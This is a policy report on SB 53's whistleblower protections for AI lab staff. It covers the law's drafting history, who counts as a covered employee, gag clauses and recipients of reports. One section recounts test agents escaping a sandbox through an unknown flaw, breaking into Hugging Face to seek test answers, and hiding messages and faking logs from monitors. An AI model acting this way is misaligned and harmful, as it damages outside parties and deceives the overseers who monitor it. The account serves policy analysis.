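# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees in California's SB 53

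## From the Right to Warn letter to SB 53

SB 53 is a California law that regulates the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), requires these companies to publish how they handle severe risks and forbids them to mislead anyone about it. Another part adds a short chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code, as sections 1107 to 1107.2. In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this chapter bars a company from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that its activities pose a grave danger to the public or that it has broken the TFAIA. The company may not use contracts to stop them from making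 these reports. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and a court may award attorney's fees to an employee who sues and wins.

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report to specified recipients. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. This condition works well for wage theft or fraud, but badly where the legislature has written no rule to violate. If a company's tests had suggested in 2024 that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and managers had released it anyway, an employee who reported this would have had to find a statute that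 the release broke, and might well have found none.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, disputed that this was a gap. They told the committee that existing law sufficed and that tying protection to illegal acts gives everyone a clear line. They have a point about clarity, because people can more easily disagree in good faith about whether a danger is substantial than about whether a company filed a report. But their first example of existing law, Labor Code section 6310, protects reports of unsafe working conditions, not an engineer's concerns about what a model might do to people outside the workplace.

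### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter

The pressure for wider protection came from inside the companies and began over money. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. Members of Congress wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the promise lasted for life and that former employees who broke it would lose all vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that signers also had to keep the agreement secret, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

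Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it would stop using and enforcing the clauses, and in July it told senators that it had voided them for current and former employees. That month, whistleblowers nonetheless complained to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required the company's consent before anyone disclosed confidential information to federal authorities, and had made employees give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers. If the complaint was right, some of these terms were already illegal under securities law. That would have helped someone with a tip about securities violations much more than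 someone worried about a badly tested model.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, set out what its thirteen signatories wanted from AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter. It raised the problem described above, that ordinary protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated".

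They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the company may not retaliate for such criticism by blocking vested economic benefits.
2. Current and former employees get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets these people raise concerns publicly as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
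4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Accounts of the letter often omit a concession in its fourth principle. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, concerns should go through it first, and they claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only until then. An internal hotline alone would not qualify, because the process also had to reach regulators and an outside body. OpenAI says it opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for its staff in March 2024, three months before the letter appeared.

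The Right to Warn letter was addressed to companies. By September, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) was asking Congress for a law that would give insiders a clear point of contact and protect those who use it. California's legislature had already passed a bill with both provisions.

### SB 1047 and the governor's panel

That bill was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Under its whistleblower terms, in section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an employee could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with evidence that a developer was breaching the bill's safety duties. An employee could also report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon that the model helped to create, even if the employer had broken no law. The model did not have to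 be one of the large ones that the rest of the bill regulated.

The bill also defined "employee" broadly, to include corporate officers, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. Developers had to offer an anonymous internal reporting process, open it to their contractors' staff, and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. The bill still fell short of the Right to Warn letter. It did not extend the anonymous process to regulators or an independent organisation, and it did not protect employees who went public.

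Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The objections the committee quotes from his veto message are about which models the bill regulated and how strictly, not about whistleblowers. He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

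The panel's June 2025 report identified the same gap with a sharper example. The panel observed that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk and still violate no existing law. It said only that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of" activities, perhaps by borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. The San Francisco Public Press describes the panel as having recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. The passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes is milder, and it deals with what people may report more than with who may report it.

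### Anthropic's alternative

Another way to close the gap is to leave whistleblower law alone and make more conduct illegal. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed this approach. Under the proposal, the law would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and certify that they follow it, and would make them liable if they lied about doing so. Because the lie would then be a violation of law, existing whistleblower protections would apply to anyone who reported it.

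In the panel's example, a company's framework promises outside testing before each release. A team skips the testing, and the company announces that it followed the framework. An engineer who knows the testing was skipped now has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and section 1102.5 protects her report. She only has to compare what the company promised with what it did, not show that anyone was in danger or argue about how likely a catastrophe is. Her job title doesn't matter, since section 1102.5 applies to all employees.

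The weakness is that the company writes its own commitments. If it commits to little in its framework, it can do alarming things and describe them truthfully. If nobody foresaw a danger when drafting the framework, employees have no lie to report.

Section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, prohibits companies covered by the act from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits the largest companies from making such statements about whether they implement and comply with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

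It is harder to establish whether Wiener took the idea from Anthropic. His February 2025 draft already protected employees who reported false or misleading statements about risk, but it did not outlaw the statements. The 8 July draft, dated one day after Anthropic's post, outlawed false statements about catastrophic risk. The committee's July summary of the bill does not include the clause closest to Anthropic's proposal, on compliance with a company's own framework, but its September summary does.

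The final act goes beyond the proposal in two ways. It requires a large company to "comply with" the framework it has published, so the skipped test in the example above is a violation even if the company never mentions it. The Labor Code chapter also protects covered employees who report a serious danger, even when no one has lied or broken a rule.

By June 2026 Anthropic (2026) was asking for more than it had a year earlier. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the federal government, keeps the ban on false statements and adds dedicated whistleblower rules. Developers would have to maintain anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors. The law would forbid retaliation against "persons who report in good faith" to the responsible agency, federal authorities or other appropriate recipients, and would forbid contracts that restrict such reports. This would protect more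 people than SB 53, because the California bill had dropped contractors the previous September.

### How the drafts narrowed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as little more than a statement of intent. The first full draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dated 27 February, contained the whistleblower chapter and a plan for a public computing cluster, but no transparency duties. Its definition of "employee", copied from SB 1047, covered ordinary employees in any role, corporate officers, and those contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm.

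After the panel reported, Wiener added the transparency rules. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill still protected employees in general. Contractors had weaker protection by then. A developer could not use contracts or policies to stop a firm that supplied risk-related services, or that firm's staff, from reporting to the authorities, but the ban on retaliation covered only employees.

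The decisive changes came between 2 and 5 September, days before the session ended. The amendments removed protection for contractors, which the committee said left outside auditors and red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack a model and find its flaws, with no protection under the chapter. They also narrowed protection from all employees to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (a short list of grave events, such as a loss of control that injures someone). In February, nearly the same phrase had limited only which contractors qualified, while every employee qualified automatically.

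The bill also narrowed what a person could report. The July version covered company activities that posed a catastrophic risk, but the September version requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

Some of the changes broadened the protections. The July text defined catastrophic risk by harm to more than 100 people, and the September text lowered the number to 50. In July the committee had proposed exempting companies with revenue of $100 million or less from the whole bill, including the whistleblower rules. The final act bans retaliation at every company above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue. Overall, the chapter came to cover a few more employers but far fewer of their workers. The Senate agreed to the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

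The fullest account of who asked for the narrowing comes from Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He argued that if too many people have access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly against a company "goes really high". The sponsors wanted to protect the public, but they also took seriously the labs' wish to keep their trade secrets and avoid being drawn into public or private disputes.

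This is not a very strong argument about trade secrets. The chapter protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not leaks to a newspaper or a competitor. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials who pass them on to other parts of government to weigh trade secrets heavily. The argument is stronger when applied to the number of disputes, since each additional protected worker is a possible plaintiff with favourable rules of proof. Even then, the gain to the companies is partial, because section 1107.1(j) leaves section 1102.5 untouched and expressly preserves the right of employees outside the covered group to report violations of the TFAIA. A software engineer with no safety duties can therefore still report a false statement or a company's failure to follow its framework.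 In September she lost the chapter's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which was the original reason for the chapter.

Gandhi's account is also nearly the only one. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. His office declined to name those involved, although a spokesman acknowledged talks with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. The legislature released letters from opponents who objected to the early whistleblower terms, but no direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

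Some early supporters regretted the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning" and argued that the broadest definition always best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" terms but got protection only for certain people in certain parts of a company. The law's text supports their complaint about who qualifies, but not the newspaper's further claim that employees have no protection until harm has occurred. The law uses critical safety incidents to define who counts as a covered employee, and that employee may report a danger or a violation.

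### Which companies, and what they must do

The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The act bans retaliation and gag terms at both kinds of company, but requires only large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

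The same split runs through the TFAIA, and it matters to whistleblowers because each duty is something that an employee can report a company for breaking. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury;
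- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. By default, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The legislature set no standard for these frameworks, so how much an employee could report depends in part on how much the company chose to promise.

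The act names no company and does not require registration, so outsiders have to work out which companies qualify as large frontier developers. Revenue does little to narrow the list, because OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions of dollars in 2025, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed the $500 million threshold long ago. For xAI, the revenue of its affiliates also counts. The harder test is computing power, which companies seldom disclose. The models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell leave no serious doubt that all three qualify. xAI and Meta very probably do too. Microsoft and Amazon are likely candidates, but their status depends on the size of training runs that they have not made public. The definition has no geographical limit, so a Chinese developer such as Alibaba could formally meet it.

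Lists of covered developers drawn up when the act took effect in January 2026 are now unreliable. Training runs have grown, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. The revenue test also resets every January. The act is ambiguous about how to count computing power, because the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a startup that adapts another company's very large open model inherits that model's total and becomes a frontier developer. The trade groups asked the legislature to clarify how the act treats such developers, but the final text does not.

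The computing threshold determines which companies the chapter binds. Once a company is a frontier developer, its covered employees may report a danger from any of its general-purpose models, whatever the model's size. The chapter does not protect employees of a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations, even if its models are dangerous. The trade groups raised this objection to the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful systems, and the governor's panel had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that the computing power needed for a catastrophically capable model may fall. For federal law, Anthropic now suggests a threshold of 10^25 operations combined with either $500 million in annual revenue from AI or $1 billion a year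 in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a company that spends heavily before it has much revenue. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only a new act can change the thresholds.

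## Who is protected, and for reporting what

SB 53 gives different rights to two groups of employees. Covered employees may report violations of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), and may report a grave danger even when the company has broken no law. All other employees have to rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers violations of the TFAIA. Section 1107.1(j) of the bill's final text confirms that these employees may also report violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. For example, if managers punish a safety evaluator for a protected report, a designer who is not a covered employee can tell the Attorney General.

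| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of the TFAIA | A violation of another law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Any other employee | No protection under either law | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Independent contractor | No protection under either law | No protection under either law | No protection under either law |

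### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code chapter lists four such incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
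- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

It is unclear how many people the chapter protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the closest legal analysis of the chapter, describes a narrow and a broad reading. Under the narrow reading, only a lab's safety team qualifies, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks. Under the broad reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security qualifies, which could be a substantial share of a company. The reasoning is that stolen weights are a loss of property and security staff work to prevent the theft.

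Courts must construe the act liberally, which favours the broad reading. But the legislature deliberately replaced "employee" with "covered employee" in September 2025, and a court will not want to undo that change. A court will most likely settle on a reading between the broad and narrow ones. An engineer who guards the servers that hold the weights fits the plain words of the definition whatever her department, while a technician who resets passwords probably doesn't. It is less clear whether someone who spends one week a year helping with safety tests counts as "responsible".

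The TFAIA has its own list of critical safety incidents, which includes the theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. A security engineer may therefore be a covered employee because she is responsible for a kind of theft that her employer need not report to the state. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the person who drafts the company's transparency reports, and knows best whether they are true, may not be covered, because the definition depends on responsibility for incidents and not for the TFAIA's other duties. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead.

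### What counts as a catastrophic danger

A covered employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

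- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold. But serious injuries also count toward the threshold, and the exact number matters little when harm can spread. Nobody can tell in advance whether an engineered virus would seriously harm 49 people or 5,000, so a good reason to fear one is usually a good reason to fear the other. The number matters more for harm that can only reach a limited number of people, such as an attack on the computers of one small hospital.

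The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up case by case. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over its chatbot, and their claims include that it coached people to kill themselves (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An employee with evidence of such deaths would be reporting many separate incidents, none involving the kinds of conduct on the list, so even a safety evaluator would need to point to a broken law to be protected.

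The Institute for Law & AI also reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. The definition may be broader than that, because it depends on human oversight, intervention and supervision rather than on who ordered the attack. For example, a criminal who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone for two days has directed the attack but hardly supervised it.

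The act excludes a risk in three cases. These are when the risk comes from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, when it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, and when the model did not materially contribute to harm done in combination with other software. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the federal exclusion, citing nuclear tests in Nevada that were lawful but made people ill. It is unclear how far this exclusion covers companies that sell models to the military. If an employee reports that such a model resists control, the company could call this a risk from federal activity, and she could answer that the fault lies in the company's own development work. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and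 a federal body.

"Reasonable cause to believe" is the ordinary standard in California whistleblower law. It requires more than sincerity but much less than proof. An employee only has to believe, on reasonable grounds, that a material risk exists, and test results or server logs could supply those grounds. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the test when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove that a risk would cause the required damage. But the employee does need reasonable beliefs about several things at once, including the kind of conduct and the scale of the harm, and lawyers can contest each of them.

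### Reports before any harm

SB 53 protects employees who report concerns before any harm has occurred, because critical safety incidents only determine who is covered. An employee whose job is to prevent a loss of control is covered before one happens, and the danger she may report results from a risk, which concerns future harm. She may also report a violation of the TFAIA, such as a false statement about testing, even if it hurt no one. The San Francisco Public Press is therefore wrong that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. Luskin makes the same mistake in treating the incidents as events that must happen before a concern is worth reporting.

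An employee may report that the company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. This is the one kind of report that usually requires harm to have occurred first, because most such incidents involve harm by definition. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer.

Under section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property. This matters only for the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, the only places where the chapter mentions property damage. If a model attacked a bank, did $200 million of damage and wiped $5 billion off the bank's market value, the $5 billion would not count as property damage. The newspaper also misreads this section, as barring whistleblowers from suing to recover the value their shares lose after a disclosure. The TFAIA contains the same clause, although it has no provisions on whistleblowers'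 losses. Section 1107.2 does not address whether a company may take away an employee's own shares as punishment, which is a question about retaliation.

### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer finds that an unreleased model guides testers through steps they could not have worked out alone in making a nerve agent. She is a covered employee on any reading. She does not have to wait for the release to report this, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment. The company's best argument is that the same steps are in published journals, so she needs evidence of what the model adds, such as a comparison with testers who had only a search engine. The company might also say it plans to filter out such answers before release, and a court would then have to decide whether the danger was still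 specific and substantial.

A product engineer sees the same results in a shared document. If she builds the filters meant to block those answers, she can argue that she is "addressing" the risk and is therefore a covered employee. If she works on the payment page, she can't make that argument and has to find a violation of law instead. There may well be one, since the company may have skipped safeguards that its framework requires or described the test results falsely in its transparency report.

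In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Any OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe the allegation could have reported it under section 1102.5.

But if the company describes the results truthfully and its framework permits the release, the engineer on the payment page has no protected report to make. Luskin argues that California's courts would still help her, because they let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Those suits must rest on a policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation, though, so she would have much the same problem.

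Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a red-teamer who works for the developer as an independent contractor, even if she discovered the problem. Her best argument is that she is legally an employee. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that people who work full-time for one lab on long contracts could make this case, but someone who tests models for several clients on her own schedule probably could not. If a red-teamer is employed by an outside testing firm, section 1102.5 binds that firm as her employer, but neither law stops the developer from dropping the firm.

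### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains how it happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It confined the models to a network whose only route outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in partly by using stolen credentials. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI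 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody was hurt, and nothing made public suggests damage near $1 billion. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to incidents of deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. KQED says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to elicit hacking.

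This matters because METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The state could still reasonably say that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, but Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. His office later said that the law does not make every cybersecurity incident reportable, which leaves open whether this one was.

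OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. *The New York Times* reported the exchange, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

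The state's finding about the attack doesn't determine whether SB 53 protected such a warning. If the employee's job included monitoring or securing the models, she was probably a covered employee, and executives with authority over her were proper recipients. The law's list of conduct includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from control. The difficulty is the scale of harm required, because she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poorly monitored agents with strong hacking skills created a material risk of harm to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage. A court should judge that by what she knew when she wrote, not by the five datasets the agents eventually reached. Her claim would be weaker if her email said only that monitoring was inadequate, without explaining what the agents could do if they got out.

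An employee without safety duties would have been protected only for reporting a violation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. If those policies included OpenAI's frontier AI framework, or if the statements concerned how it managed catastrophic risk, any employee who knew the facts could have reported a breach of the TFAIA.

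Xinhua reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Staying silent about the rest would not by itself break the ban on misleading statements, but presenting the 27 as the full count might. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that the company has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

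In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in investigating the attack. Their work probably makes them covered employees. That alone would not make the dismissals unlawful, because the chapter protects covered employees from punishment for a protected report, not from dismissal in general.

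### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, after she objected to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal the following month. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised, and she denied the misconduct the company alleged.

She led the team that sets rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. If those rules covered weapons or hacking, she may have been a covered employee, but SB 53 still would not have protected her objection, because the effects of sexual content on users are not a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 could have protected it only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, so if she objected in 2025, a court would also have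 to decide whether the chapter applies to punishment after that date for a report made before it.

### New York, railways and airlines

New York's labor law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". California uses nearly the same phrase but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, which New York does not. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to one person can be enough in New York, and the state also protects contractors. Suppose a product engineer in California and a colleague in the same company's New York office both report that a model could help someone poison a dozen people. If no law has been broken, only the colleague in New York has protection. New York's AI safety act, the RAISE Act, relies on this existing rule.

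The San Francisco Public Press reports that aviation and rail laws also protect employees and contractors who report hazards, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This is true of federal rail law, which protects good-faith reports of hazardous safety or security conditions and also binds railways' contractors. The main aviation statute is closer to section 1102.5, since it covers information about actual or alleged violations of aviation safety rules. Aviation has so many detailed rules that most serious hazards will involve a violation. Frontier AI has very few, so a law that protects only reports of violations leaves out many more hazards.

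Before SB 53, New York's law, the rail statute and California's patient safety law already protected reports of unsafe practices that may be legal, although Wiener told the newspaper that he knew of no earlier law that did.

### The case for a narrow group

The "reasonable cause" standard already filters out uninformed reports, whoever makes them. This weakens the best argument for limiting the danger reports to covered employees, which is that those who assess the risks are likely to make better-informed reports, an advantage the Institute for Law & AI lists. An engineer who read the evaluator's results has the same evidence as the evaluator, and a contracted red-teamer may have produced it.

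Concern for trade secrets is a weak reason to protect fewer employees, since any employee can already give the Attorney General confidential documents that show a breach of the TFAIA. Protecting fewer employees probably does reduce the number of reports officials must sort through.

Every employee can report a violation, and a safety evaluator can report a clear weapons risk with some confidence. Luskin therefore goes too far in arguing that the limits will frighten off employees with reasonable concerns and make the law "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. But the fear is realistic for people who can't be sure they are covered. Before she reports, a security engineer has to guess how a court will interpret the definition of a covered employee, which no court has done yet, and she may lose her job if she guesses wrong. She can reduce the risk by also reporting a commitment in the company's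 framework that it has broken, if she can find one, because section 1102.5 would protect that part of her report whatever her job.

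## Gag clauses, protected recipients and anonymous internal reporting

People who work at AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, and SB 53 limits what these agreements can forbid. Under section 1107.1(a) (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Subdivision (b) also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5, such as reports of fraud.

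A company therefore breaks the law as soon as it puts such a clause in a contract, even if it never invokes it. This matters because a clause can silence people without ever reaching a court. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a March report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. It found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. (Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.)

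An earlier SEC rule, Rule 21F-17, makes it a violation merely to impose a silencing agreement, and the SEC enforces it. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also bans imposing such agreements, but its whistleblower chapter gives no agency the job of looking for gag clauses and relies mostly on employees to bring cases. Employees who wrongly believe that their contracts silence them are unlikely to sue.

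The act addresses that mistake by requiring frontier developers of every size to tell covered employees their rights. A company can post a notice permanently in each workplace, provided that new employees get an equivalent notice and remote ones get it periodically. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that she acknowledges it. Luskin considers the posting of rights one of the law's useful features. The yearly notice may do more than a posted one for someone who can't tell whether she is covered, because a company that sends it only to selected employees has more or less conceded that they are covered.

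The ban on gag terms covers only protected reports. A company can still forbid its staff to give confidential information to journalists or the public. This chapter also does not stop it from asking a departing employee to promise never to criticise it, as long as she remains free to make protected reports. The ban does not protect outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that a lab can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop a testing organisation from taking an ignored concern to a regulator, or even to the lab's own board.

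Some companies say their agreements restrict employees less than the law allows. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published their survey answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI said it has no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones in specific cases. Google DeepMind said its clauses restrict only public disclosure, and Anthropic said it has none that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

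### Threats to equity

Under SB 53, section 1107.1 forbids a company to retaliate but does not list forms of retaliation. It mentions neither pay nor equity, though the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law protects salary and benefits but not equity. If a company cancelled an employee's vested shares because she wrote to the Attorney General, a court would very probably call that retaliation. A contract that made her forfeit the shares for writing would probably also count as one that "prevents" a report, although the company could argue that it only penalized the report.

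The chapter does not protect public criticism. A company could still threaten the equity of a departing employee who criticises it in the press, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreements, unless another law prevents this.

Tender offers are harder to classify. Shares in a private company have no public market, so employees often can't sell them until the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. If the company leaves a whistleblower out, she keeps her shares but may be unable to sell them. Sayidali and colleagues worry that courts applying the proposed federal protections might treat the value of private-company equity as speculative, and a California court could do the same. They suggest expressly defining equity clawbacks as retaliation, which SB 53 does not do.

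Section 1107.1 also does not mention former employees, so its protection may depend on timing. The ban on gag contracts should apply to an exit agreement that a company offers a covered employee before she leaves. But if the company excludes her from a tender offer two years after she leaves because of a report she made after leaving, it can argue that she was no longer an employee when she made the report.

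### Who can receive a report

A covered employee has protection under the chapter if she reports to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her, such as her manager or an executive;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The act does not define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase is broad but may not include members of Congress. OpenAI's policy, adopted on 12 January 2026, names Congress among the outside authorities to which staff may report without fear of retaliation (OpenAI, 2026). But the nonprofit AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. An employee with evidence of a violation has stronger protection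 under section 1102.5, which covers testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing or inquiry.

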